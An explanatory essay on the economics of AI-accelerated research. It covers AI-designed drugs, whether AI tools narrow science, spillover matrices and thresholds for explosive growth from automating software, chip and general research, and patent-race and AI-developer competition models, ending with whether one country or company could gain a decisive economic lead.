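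Raising only the phase 1 success rate saves little money. Suppose 100 candidates enter trials and the phase 1 success rate rises from 50 to 85 percent, while the phase 2 rate stays at 40 percent. Then 34 candidates reach phase 3 instead of 20. But each one still requires two and a half phase 2 trials on average, so the saving comes only from phase 1, the cheapest stage of human testing.

Since phase 1 mainly tests safety, AI may be better at designing safe molecules than at finding out what causes a disease. Roland reports that the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for an already known target. Some of the phase 1 advantage could also come from the choice of familiar targets rather than from AI.

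The most advanced success is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two phase 3 trials, Takeda (2026) reported that about 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo and 30 to 32 percent on apremilast, an older pill. In another trial, more than 2.5 times as many patients reached completely clear skin with zasocitinib as with Sotyktu, a newer rival, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for approval and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

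These are strong results for the drug but weaker evidence about AI. Zasocitinib acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, TYK2, so its designers were improving on a known approach. There is also no agreed standard for how much of the work software must do before a drug counts as "AI-designed".

IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a page from an AI vendor, reports that no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. It ranks Insilico Medicine's rentosertib as the most advanced candidate, even though Takeda has already applied for approval of zasocitinib. The ranking probably reflects a stricter definition of AI discovery. Other candidates have failed. IntuitionLabs also notes that Schrödinger, a software and drug company, stopped work on SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

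### Language models in the laboratory

Language models can help with a wider range of tasks than AlphaFold can, so they could be more important in Jones's model. They can suggest experiments, explain methods and analyse results, but someone still has to handle the cells and chemicals.

In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Access to the models produced no significant gain on the primary endpoint, the main outcome a trial sets out to measure, though this doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't show what current ones can do, and experienced biologists might benefit differently from novices.

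Claims that AI has made discoveries are hard to assess when people did much of the work. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Anthropic credited its model, Claude, with a part in the discovery. *The New York Times* examined the claim in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may still have saved time on the final steps, but any measure of the effort behind the discovery should also include those four years of research.

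One widely cited study provides no evidence of how much AI speeds up research. In 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers described what he presented as an experiment with AI at an unnamed materials company. *May 2025 Updates* (Clancy 2025) recounts that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reviewed the paper internally and called for its withdrawal from public discussion. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor said they had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

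### Whether prediction tools narrow research

AI may also change what scientists study. A program that learns from existing data may work best on well-studied subjects and draw researchers towards them. Researchers would then duplicate more of one another's work, which lowers λ, and leave other areas unexplored. Clancy found evidence of this narrowing in studies of gene maps and of early prediction programs in structural biology.

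Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for the same effect across science, using a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers. According to the University of Chicago's summary, *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but AI adoption is associated with a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics and 22 percent less engagement between scientists. The difference in output probably overstates how much AI increases a typical scientist's output, since productive, well-funded scientists may be more likely to use it.

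Studies of AlphaFold2 disagree about whether it narrowed research. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold2 could predict with high confidence. They estimate that full coverage raised the number of experimental structures by 41 percent. The increase came from further work on proteins that already had a structure. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and laboratories produced fewer structures with previously unknown folds.

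Sun and colleagues found that biologists studied new proteins more often than the earlier trend predicted. Before AlphaFold2, the share of structures that were novel had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend.

Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another, so they cannot detect a change that affected all proteins equally. Sun and colleagues compare the whole field with its own past, so they could mistake a decline that was ending anyway for an effect of AlphaFold2. This difference in method does not fully explain the conflict, because Sun and colleagues found that the change was concentrated in proteins with confident predictions, but Mohnen and Gans found no rise in first structures for those proteins.

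Hill and Stein's results suggest that papers have come to cover a wider range of proteins, but they don't show the same broadening in protein structures. Biologists could be studying more proteins while the laboratories that determine structures concentrate on familiar ones.

The effect may also change as AI does more of the work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that innovate by combining existing ideas. Under some conditions, a little automation encourages firms to combine ideas from more distant fields, because AI makes this easier. With more automation, rivals also innovate faster and displace new products sooner, so risky projects earn less and firms turn to smaller improvements.

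### From biology back to AI

There is much less evidence about how biology contributes to AI. Biology's clearest contribution is data. AlphaFold2 was trained on experimental structures and protein sequences, and later models can be trained on the structures that biologists determine with AlphaFold2's help.

Mohnen and Gans found that this new data includes more information than earlier data about how proteins change shape and bind to other molecules, but fewer examples from unfamiliar protein families. A laboratory that determines the structure of an unfamiliar protein pays the full cost, while much of the benefit may go to whoever trains the next prediction program, so laboratories may determine too few of these structures.

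However, Mohnen and Gans did not measure how much the new data improves later programs. Better protein data would mainly help AI that works on biology, and there is little reason to expect it to make language models better at AI research. Neuroscience helped inspire early neural networks, but this history does not give a value for s either. The spillover from biology to general AI is probably small at present, though this judgement is based on a lack of evidence rather than a measurement.

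## How progress in one field raises research productivity in another

The link from AI to biology is one of many between research fields. Chip makers use software to design chips, programmers need chips to test software, and both depend on money that the rest of the economy earns. If such links form a loop, a gain in one field can help the others make progress that in turn helps the first. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much of the gain returns.

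In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive the condition for explosive growth with any number of linked fields. They call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising.

### From one field to many

Progress in a single field with a β above 0 slows down unless research effort keeps growing or the field's own technology adds enough to that effort. The latter may happen when AI does AI research.

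Two fields can overcome this together even if neither could alone. Suppose that human effort is constant in both, but better technology in each field raises the pace of discovery in the other:

growth rate of A₁ = θ₁ × A₂^p₁ × A₁^(−β₁)

growth rate of A₂ = θ₂ × A₁^p₂ × A₂^(−β₂)

The exponent p₁ is the percentage by which the first field's pace rises when the second field's technology improves by 1 percent. Dividing p₁ by β₁ gives the long-run *cross-field spillover*, s₁, just as dividing λ by β gives r.

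A 1 percent gain in the first field eventually raises the second by s₂ percent, and this in turn raises the first by s₁ × s₂ percent. Growth is explosive if more comes back than went out:

s₁ × s₂ > 1, or equivalently p₁ × p₂ > β₁ × β₂

For example, let β₁ be 1, β₂ be 0.2, p₁ be 0.5 and p₂ be 0.3. Then s₁ is 0.5, s₂ is 1.5 and their product is 0.75. A small gain in the first field is three quarters as large after one trip around the loop, so the effect dies out. If p₂ were 0.5, s₂ would be 2.5 and the product 1.25, so each trip would add more than the last.

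When there are many fields, a gain in one can feed back to it by many routes. Davidson and colleagues therefore put all the spillovers into a matrix, with a row for each field that receives them and a column for each field that produces them. Growth is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. When small gains in several fields pass through the matrix repeatedly, the proportions between them usually settle down. From then on, each round multiplies every field's gain by the largest eigenvalue.

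Software and chips make a good example because both add to AI labour, the amount of work that AI systems can do. With a fixed budget for chips, doubling software efficiency doubles AI labour, and so does doubling the computation that a dollar buys. Suppose that AI does half the tasks in software research, where r is 1, and 14 percent of those in chip research, where r is 5. If AI and human work substitute smoothly, 1 percent more AI labour eventually improves software by 0.5 percent (1 × 0.5) and chips by 0.7 percent (5 × 0.14). These are the spillovers:

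| | From software | From chips |
|---|---|---|
| To software | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| To chips | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If software improves by 0.5 percent and chips by 0.7 percent, AI labour rises by 1.2 percent, which leads to further gains of 0.6 percent in software and 0.84 percent in chips. Each round's gains are 1.2 times those of the round before, so the eigenvalue is 1.2. Software's effect on itself is only 0.5 and chips' effect on themselves is only 0.7, so either field would slow down on its own, but together they accelerate.

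### The loop through the economy

AI labour also depends on spending on chips. If people invest a constant share of economic output in chips, this spending grows with output. AI can raise output by doing part of the work of producing goods and services, and part of general research, meaning research that raises productivity outside software and chips.

With these links added, the condition for explosive growth is:

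1 × (share of software research) + 5 × (share of hardware research) + 0.53 × (share of general research) + (share of production) > 1

Each share is the fraction of human tasks that AI takes over. The condition is a sum because all four activities affect one another through AI labour. In plain terms, growth is explosive if a dollar spent on running AI ultimately produces more than a dollar of output.

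The multipliers 1 and 5 are values of r for software and chips. The 0.53 appears to be the r of 0.32 estimated from Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy, divided by labour's share of income, about 60 percent. The division allows for the extra buildings and machines that a more productive economy can afford.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Multiplier | Share needed if AI does nothing elsewhere |
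|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 0.53 | Not enough even at 100% |
| Production | 1 | 100% |
| All four equally | 7.53 in total | 13% |

Strictly, full automation of software research only reaches the threshold, so growth would be explosive if AI did anything useful elsewhere as well.

Growth would speed up well before the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that the economy's long-run growth rate would double once AI did 8 percent of tasks everywhere. At 8 percent the sum is 0.6, so each gain leads to a second gain 60 percent as large, a third 36 percent as large, and so on. As the sum approaches 1, the later gains shrink more slowly and their total becomes much larger.

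The simulation starts with AI doing all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other three activities. The sum is then 1.33, and output becomes infinite within six years. Real output cannot become infinite, so some limit missing from the simulation would have to slow growth first. The result still implies extremely fast growth before then.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop can also operate inside a single company. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the AI better. This can happen without any new algorithms, and to some extent it already does. A single company can buy more chips without greatly raising their price, but the whole industry may not be able to. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one inside AI research, and their calibration leaves out these larger loops.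 Including them would require five more estimates, such as how strongly output responds to AI capability.

### How much depends on chips

Most of the 7.53 comes from chip research. Without that research, the threshold for equal automation would be about 40 percent instead of 13 percent. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the r of 5 for chips, which is based on transistor counts. But AI labour depends on how much computation a dollar buys. If computation per dollar grew only half as fast as transistor counts, r would be 2.5.

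The table shows how the results change with other values of r, while the remaining multipliers stay the same.

| Assumed returns | Equal automation needed | Sum in the simulated economy |
|---|---|---|
| Software 1, chips 5 | 13% | 1.33 |
| Software 1, chips 2.5 | 20% | 1.20 |
| Software 1, chips 1 | 28% | 1.13 |
| Software 0.5, chips 5 | 14% | 0.83 |
| Software 2.1, chips 5 | 12% | 2.43 |

The simulated economy depends less on chips because AI already does all its software research. Even if chip research contributed nothing, the sum would be 1.08. But the sum would fall below 1 if r for software were below about 0.67. Most estimates of r are higher than that, though the ranges of several include values that low.

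Chips matter more for the timing. In a simple one-field loop, the time until output becomes infinite is inversely proportional to how far the loop's strength exceeds 1. If output takes six years to become infinite when the excess is 0.33, it would take about ten years at 0.20 and more than sixty at 0.03. According to the column, growth just above the threshold could likewise take many decades to become infinite.

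The condition also describes the long run, and an r of 5 takes a long time to have its full effect. If chip research doubled permanently, chips would eventually be 32 times as good as they would otherwise have been. After six years, they would be only about four times as good if λ is 1, and about twice as good if λ is 0.5. Manufacturers would also have to build factories for the new chips, and computing companies would need electricity to run them.

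### When tasks cannot replace one another

The 13 percent threshold depends on the assumption that extra work on some tasks can always make up for less work on others. Under this assumption, enough AI doing a fixed share of research can raise progress without limit. Tadepalli objects to a similar assumption in models where only the amount of AI labour grows, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

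If tasks are complements, meaning that slow progress on one limits the gains from progress on the others, the loop weakens as AI labour grows. Davidson and colleagues call this weakening "endogenous dampening".

Suppose that AI does 20 percent of the tasks in chip research, people do the rest, and each task starts with the same amount of work. Total research is the harmonic mean of the work done on each task, so the tasks with the least work count most. At first, 1 percent more AI labour raises research by 0.2 percent. Multiplying this by an r of 5 gives the loop through chips a strength of 1, which is exactly the threshold. After AI labour has grown tenfold, another 1 percent raises research by only 0.024 percent, and the strength of the loop falls to 0.12.

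AI can restore the loop's strength by learning new tasks. In this example, it would have to do 44 percent of the tasks by the time AI labour had grown tenfold, 71 percent after hundredfold growth and 89 percent after thousandfold growth. If AI labour grows faster, AI also has to take over the remaining tasks faster.

Davidson and colleagues show that, in general, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if new tasks are automated fast enough. This result is weaker than the 13 percent threshold because it depends on how quickly AI takes over the tasks that people still do, rather than on a fixed share. In Tadepalli's model, the share rises as AI becomes more capable. But if the last few tasks are much harder than the rest, such as judging which ideas are worth a large experiment, AI may not learn them in time.

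The simulation also changes the automated shares all at once. In practice, companies adopt AI gradually and have to reorganize their work to benefit from it. The six years would therefore start only when AI could do all software research, which could take a long time. The automated share in the rest of the economy could also keep rising gradually beyond 5 percent, which would strengthen the loop. The simulation is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting a date.

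### What patents show about flows between fields

Economists often measure knowledge flows with patents, since each patent cites earlier ones. If many chemistry patents cite work on electronics, for example, chemistry probably depends on knowledge from electronics, which makes electronics "upstream" of chemistry.

In *Innovation Network* (2016), Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr mapped links between technology fields using 1.8 million US patents. They measured how often and how quickly patents in each field cited patents in the others before 1995. They then predicted each field's patenting from 1995 to 2004 using only earlier patents in the other fields it tended to cite. A field with 10 percent more predicted patents had about 8 percent more actual ones.

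The predictions explained 55 percent of the variation in patenting. Much of this is because large fields tend to stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at changes within each field over time, the predictions explained 14 percent. The results also depended on keeping at least some computer and communications fields in the data, so they may apply less to slower-moving technologies.

Most citations were to patents in the same field, and the ten most important upstream classes accounted for most of the measurable influence from other fields. A matrix of real spillovers between fields would therefore have large entries on its diagonal, a few sizeable ones elsewhere, and many close to zero.

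Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, built a similar network from over 36 million patents worldwide. They also tested whether the links only reflected common causes, such as rising demand that encourages invention in several fields at once. Such causes should make a field's patenting move with both the fields it learns from (upstream) and the fields that learn from it (downstream). In US data, patenting rose with earlier upstream patenting (coefficient 0.56) but not with earlier downstream patenting (coefficient −0.11, standard error 0.15). The downstream estimate is consistent with a small effect, but not with one as large as the upstream effect.

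Liu and Ma got almost the same coefficient, 0.58, when they used only the changes in upstream patenting predicted by R&D tax rules. Tax changes are less likely than demand to affect both fields directly, so this is fairly good evidence that knowledge from one field helps another.

This evidence is weaker for the loop between software, chips and the economy. In Davidson and colleagues' model, that loop works mainly through researchers' purchases, such as computing power. Liu and Ma found that links through purchases differ considerably from links through citations. Patenting among a sector's suppliers had a smaller and statistically insignificant effect on the sector's own patenting (coefficient 0.26, standard error 0.17). But most of those purchases were materials and parts for production, and AI that does research may have a much larger effect.

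Liu and Ma use the same kind of mathematics to study how a country should divide its research budget. The eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue measures how important each field is to long-run growth. A country that wanted to maximize growth would give the most central field about twice as much R&D as the fifth most central and about thirty times as much as the fiftieth. They estimate that dividing US research spending optimally would be worth the same as a permanent 8 percent rise in consumption. They also find that the United States spends too little on the patent class that includes semiconductors, which is consistent with the large role of chips in the growth model but is based on different evidence.

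Patent citations are an imperfect record of what inventors learned. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) notes that patents cite more earlier work than they used to, with large differences between fields. Companies in some fields cite strategically, and patent laws and examination rules affect the counts. *Technology networks* avoids citations by measuring how often regions that are strong in one field later become strong in another, but this pattern could also arise because a region has good universities or investors.

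None of these studies gives a value of s, because they measure relationships between numbers of patents rather than between levels of technology. Patent counts also miss much AI research, which appears in papers and open-source code instead. The US patents in Liu and Ma's study were all filed before the end of 2014, so they cannot show how much today's AI contributes to other fields.

### Where biotechnology fits

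AI speeds up biotechnology research, but biotechnology seems to contribute little to general AI research. In the spillover matrix, biology's row therefore has a substantial entry from AI, while its column is nearly empty. A link into a field with no path back does not raise the matrix's largest eigenvalue, however strong the link is, so biology can speed up without helping to make AI progress explosive.

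In the model with smooth substitution, the spillover from AI labour to medicine equals medicine's r multiplied by the share of research tasks that AI does. If r were 0.5 and the share 40 percent, the spillover would be 0.2. Ten times as much AI labour would then eventually make medicine about 1.6 times as advanced as it would otherwise be. If AI labour grew by 50 percent a year, it would eventually add about 8 percent a year to medical progress. That extra growth would fade if AI labour stopped growing.

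Clinical trials would probably make the real gains smaller and slower.

Biology can contribute to AI progress indirectly, because better medicines and crops can raise output, some of which pays for chips. But biology is only part of general research, which has the smallest multiplier, 0.53. If biology accounted for a tenth of that, automating all biological research would add about 0.05 to the sum. This could matter for an economy already very close to the threshold, but would make little difference otherwise.

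Liu and Ma's ranking seems to contradict this. Medical science comes first among their 131 patent classes, ahead of computing and semiconductors, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues place drugs at the edge of their network. The results differ partly because Liu and Ma's class is much broader and includes surgical instruments, veterinary science and hygiene.

Their centrality score also counts citations within a class. In a hypothetical network with two classes, medicine and everything else, medical patents make 90 percent of their citations to other medical patents, and the remaining patents make only 5 percent of theirs to medical patents. Medicine would still get a third of the total centrality, because its patents mostly cite one another. If medical patents made only half of their citations within the class, medicine's share would fall to about a tenth, even though other patents would cite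 it at the same rate as before.

A high score therefore doesn't show that medicine contributes much to AI. A better test would be to count how often patents and papers on computing and chips build on biological work, and to check whether those fields progress faster after advances in biology.

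## How returns to research decide who wins a race

The estimates of λ, β and r describe how fast a whole field advances, but competitors in a race care more about their progress relative to each other. If they want the same single discovery, λ determines how much a larger research effort improves the odds of making it first. If they compete for years to have the better technology, r determines how large a lasting lead the extra effort produces. If AI does the research, r also determines whether a small lead grows or shrinks.

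### A race for one discovery

Economists began to model patent races in the late 1970s. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979), each firm decides once how much to spend. That amount determines the firm's hazard rate, which is its constant chance of discovery per unit of time. With a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, for example, a firm has an 18 percent chance of success within a year. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize.

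When a discovery happens, the odds that it came from firm 1 rather than firm 2 are the ratio of their hazard rates, h₁ and h₂. Therefore:

chance that firm 1 wins = h₁ / (h₁ + h₂)

If the hazard rate is proportional to R^λ, like the pace of discovery in the ideas production function, a firm with twice its rival's effort has 2^λ times its rival's hazard rate. It wins 59 percent of the time if λ is 0.5, 67 percent if λ is 1, and 74 percent if λ is 1.5. It would need 81 times its rival's effort to win 90 percent of the time if λ is 0.5, 9 times if λ is 1, and about 4 times if λ is 1.5. These figures are illustrations, but since most evidence puts λ below 1, they suggest that a firm would have to outspend its rival many times over to become the clear favourite.

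The formula assumes that each firm's luck is independent of the other's. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, relaxes this assumption. If two firms take the same approach and need the same amount of work to solve the problem, the faster one is certain to win, even if it is only slightly faster. Extra effort is therefore worth more when rivals take the same approach. Vickers also finds that fewer firms compete as their luck becomes more closely linked.

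Firms in Loury's model spend more than would maximize their joint profit, because each counts taking the prize from a rival as a gain, although the group gains nothing. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $100 million, pay all their costs at the start and do not mind how long the discovery takes. If they spend equal amounts, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, however much they spend. But either could improve its chance by spending more than the other, so both raise their spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to the expected prize. Each firm spends more when λ is higher, $25 million if λ is 1 compared with $12.5 million if λ is 0.5, so the race uses up more of the prize.

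In Loury's full model, the spending also brings the discovery forward, which benefits the firms, but they still spend too much. Too many firms also enter the race. If very small research efforts have increasing returns, firms keep entering until expected profits fall to zero, and each firm ends up smaller than the most efficient size. This waste hurts the firms, but the public may still benefit from the race if a discovery, such as a new medicine, is worth much more to patients than to its inventor.

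Other early models reach different conclusions from similar assumptions. In Loury's model, each firm spends less when it has more rivals, though the first discovery still comes sooner. In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), firms keep spending until one wins, and each works faster when it has more rivals. Vickers points out that these results conflict less than they seem to, because a faster race also ends sooner, so each firm's total spending may still fall. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) assume that each firm ignores its own small effect on the industry's total research. Each firm then does research on an efficient scale, but there may still be too many or too few firms.

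### When a lead makes the follower give up

In these models, a firm that has searched for five years has the same chance of success next month as one that started yesterday, so no firm is ever ahead. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) describes this kind of discovery as "memory-less". Most real projects build on earlier work, so one competitor can get closer to the goal than another.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), found that even a tiny head start can make a rival drop out. In one of their models, a firm needs a fixed number of units of experience to make the discovery. Each period it can buy none, one or two, and buying two costs extra. According to Vickers's account, a follower two or more steps behind gives up at once. A follower one step behind sometimes gives up and sometimes pays to catch up. Firms that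 are level compete hard when they are close to the discovery.

The follower gives up because the leader can match any extra effort it makes, so both would spend more and the leader would still win. After the follower leaves, the leader can slow down to the pace it prefers. A follower stays in the race if it might leapfrog the leader, which means overtaking before the leader can respond. The faster firms learn about each other's progress, the smaller the lead needed to make the follower quit.

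In Christopher Harris and Vickers's model, firms take turns and can choose any amount of effort. Whether a firm is "far enough ahead" depends on each firm's distance from the goal, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. A firm that values the prize highly enough can therefore make its rival quit even if the rival is closer to the goal.

These results hold only if firms know what their effort will achieve. If progress is partly luck, a follower has some chance of catching up and usually keeps trying. Vickers analysed a race of this kind, in which the first firm to complete a given number of steps wins and firms can change their effort at any time. The cost of research rises with the square of its pace, equivalent to a λ of 0.5. The table gives his results for a prize worth 1. Pace is the chance of completing a step per unit of time, and the chances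 of winning are calculated from the paces.

| Steps left for leader and follower | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 2 and 2 (level) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% |

When two firms each have two steps left and one completes a step, that firm's speed rises slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38, while its rival's falls to 0.25. The leader then spends about 2.3 times as much as the follower. If they spent equally, the leader would win 75 percent of the time. The difference in spending raises this to 80 percent, so most of the leader's advantage comes from the step it has already completed.

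A lead does not always discourage the follower. Gilbert describes a 2003 model by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's chance of discovery depends on all the research it has done, including its current work. A leader can then do less research because its past work still counts, which gives the follower a chance to catch up. If accumulated research has diminishing returns, the follower always spends more than the leader. If it has increasing returns, the leader has a stronger reason to keep adding to its knowledge, and the follower tries to catch up only once it has accumulated enough knowledge itself. Doraszelski got most of these results from simulations, which show that these outcomes are possible but not that they are typical.

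### Who has more to gain from winning

A discovery may also be worth more to one competitor than to another. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, but if a newcomer patented a rival product, each would earn $40 million. The patent is therefore worth $60 million a year to the monopolist and $40 million to the newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the monopolist will outbid the newcomer and keep its position, which economists call pre-emption.

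In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum reached the opposite result for uncertain discoveries that make the old product worthless. The monopolist then gains less from success than a newcomer does, because the new profit mostly replaces profit it already earns, so the newcomer does more research. Gilbert notes that pre-emption can still occur when discovery is uncertain if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one.

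In a series of races, the same incentives affect whether the leader stays ahead. In the models of Vickers and, later, Jan Boone, intense price competition makes the next improvement most valuable to the firm that is already more efficient, so that firm tends to extend its lead. When competition is milder, a small improvement can be worth more to the less efficient firm, and firms may take turns leading.

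### Races without a finishing line

AI companies compete for customers every year, even if nobody makes a decisive discovery. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such companies and assumes that a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The ideas production function can show how large the gap between the two firms' technologies becomes.

Suppose that each competitor has its own technology level and learns nothing from the other. The production function implies that A^β rises in each period by an amount proportional to R^λ, so A^β works like a running total of past research. If one competitor always makes k times as much effort as the other, its total grows k^λ times as fast. In the long run:

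A₁ / A₂ = k^(λ/β) = k^r

Doubling effort therefore makes a technology 1.25 times as good if r is 0.32, as in the US productivity data. The ratio is 2 if r is 1, roughly the middle of the estimates for AI software, and 32 if r is 5, as for chips. These ratios are illustrative because they apply estimates for whole fields to single competitors, and real chip makers learn a great deal from one another and from shared suppliers.

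A 32-fold gap in chip density is equivalent to ten years of progress, because density doubles every two years. In general, a competitor with twice its rival's research effort leads by as long as the rival's effort takes to double, whatever the value of r. That lead is about ten years if effort grows 7 percent a year, as in chip research, but about eight months if effort triples every year, as it recently has in AI.

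The gap also takes time to open. If effort triples yearly and r is 1, a competitor that doubles its effort leads by a factor of 1.67 after a year when λ is 1, and by a factor of 1.38 when λ is 0.5. In both cases, the lead would eventually reach a factor of 2.

If two competitors make equal effort from now on, both add the same amount to their running totals. The leader's head start stays the same size while the totals grow, so it becomes a smaller share of them. When this proportional gap is small, it shrinks at λ times the growth rate of effort.

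With a λ of 1, the gap halves in about eight months if effort triples every year, and in about 17 years if effort grows 4 percent a year. At the faster rate, a 10 percent lead in AI software would fall to 5 percent in eight months and 2.5 percent in sixteen. With a λ of 0.5, each halving would take twice as long. An early lead can last a generation in a field where effort grows slowly, but the leader in a fast-growing field has to keep outspending its rivals.

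Equal effort is a strong assumption, because a leader with a better product may earn more and so spend more on research. If each 1 percent of technological lead raised the leader's research effort relative to the follower's by e percent, the lead would keep growing when r × e was above 1 and fade otherwise. Investors can weaken the link between lead and effort by giving the follower more money than its product has earned so far.

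### When AI does the research

The leader's head start fades because both competitors' research effort grows over time, regardless of their technology. When the follower reaches the leader's old position, it has more people and chips than the leader had at that point, so it advances from there faster than the leader did.

This advantage disappears if AI does all the research and both competitors have the same fixed stock of chips. Research effort then depends only on how good the AI is. When the follower reaches the leader's old position, it has the same research effort the leader had there and progresses at the same speed. The follower therefore repeats the leader's path with a fixed delay.

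The effect of that delay depends on r. With a three-month delay:

- If r is below 1, growth slows and the ratio between the two technologies falls towards 1.
- If r is exactly 1, the ratio stays the same. With 3-fold growth a year, the leader remains about 1.3 times as advanced.
- If r is above 1, growth accelerates and the ratio rises.

In a simple illustration of accelerating progress, capability equals 1 divided by the number of years left before it would become infinite. When the leader has one year left, a follower three months behind has 1.25 years left, so their capabilities are 1 and 0.8, a ratio of 1.25. The ratio rises to 1.5 when the leader has half a year left, to 2 at a quarter of a year, and to 3.5 at 0.1 years. It rises even though the time gap stays the same, because capability grows by a larger factor in each successive three months.

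When the leader slows down near the limits of the technology, the follower begins to catch up. If both approach the same limit, the follower reaches it about three months after the leader. A lead that widens in this way is temporary unless the leader uses it to achieve something lasting.

Unequal stocks of chips change the result. If r is below 1, a developer with twice as many chips as its rival eventually has technology that is better by a factor of 2^(r/(1 − r)), because better AI adds to its advantage in chips.

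| r | Technology ratio from doubled effort when people do the research | Technology ratio from doubled chips when AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | Rises without limit |

If r is above 1, a follower with worse algorithms but more chips can still win, because its time to the limit depends on both and its next improvements are easier to find than the leader's. If the leader's algorithms are twice as efficient, the follower reaches the limit first if it has more than 2^(1 − 1/r) times the leader's chips. That is about 1.4 times as many if r is 2, and only 12 percent more if r is 1.2, the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

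AI currently supplies only part of the research effort, and Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the feedback loop below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Under these conditions, an equally equipped follower still catches up, at a rate that depends on how fast outside inputs such as staff and chips grow. Growth in effort from better AI does not help the follower catch up, because the leader got the same boost at the same stage.

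### Could one competitor pull permanently ahead?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let its holder dominate the world completely. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain this advantage through economic growth alone. He calls the article speculative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

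The argument starts from the same accelerating path. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. In the article's simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ follows:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

A larger economy grows faster and reaches its limit sooner. Suppose one economy produces 60 percent of world output and would reach its limit in 30 years, while the other produces 40 percent and would need 45 years. The larger economy's share would rise to 71 percent after 20 years and 86 percent after 27. If both economies grew exponentially at the same rate, its share would stay at 60 percent. The larger economy's gain in share therefore depends on accelerating growth, and Davidson notes that most economists do not expect significant acceleration.

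Trade makes the condition harder to meet. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to be sure of winning by itself. Britain's share grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70 percent. (A 25 percent share cannot grow eightfold, but an eightfold rise in US output relative to everyone else's would bring its share to 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

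However, no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, require equipment and skills from many countries. Forethought replies that a leader could reduce its trade gradually or accept a temporary fall in output. If its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. Members of an alliance might also hesitate because they fear that some would later exclude the rest in the same way, although a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them.

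Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could do this. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's productive equipment and buildings, which are worth about $400 trillion in total. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled its holdings every month, it would pass that total in nine months. But Davidson estimated that such capital would take about a year to double after AI reached human level. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, far longer than its monopoly would probably last. He later judged faster doubling more plausible, since AI might improve a lot before the company started to build.

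A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled the rest would stay ahead even after others had caught up with its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources, particularly if other countries understood their importance.

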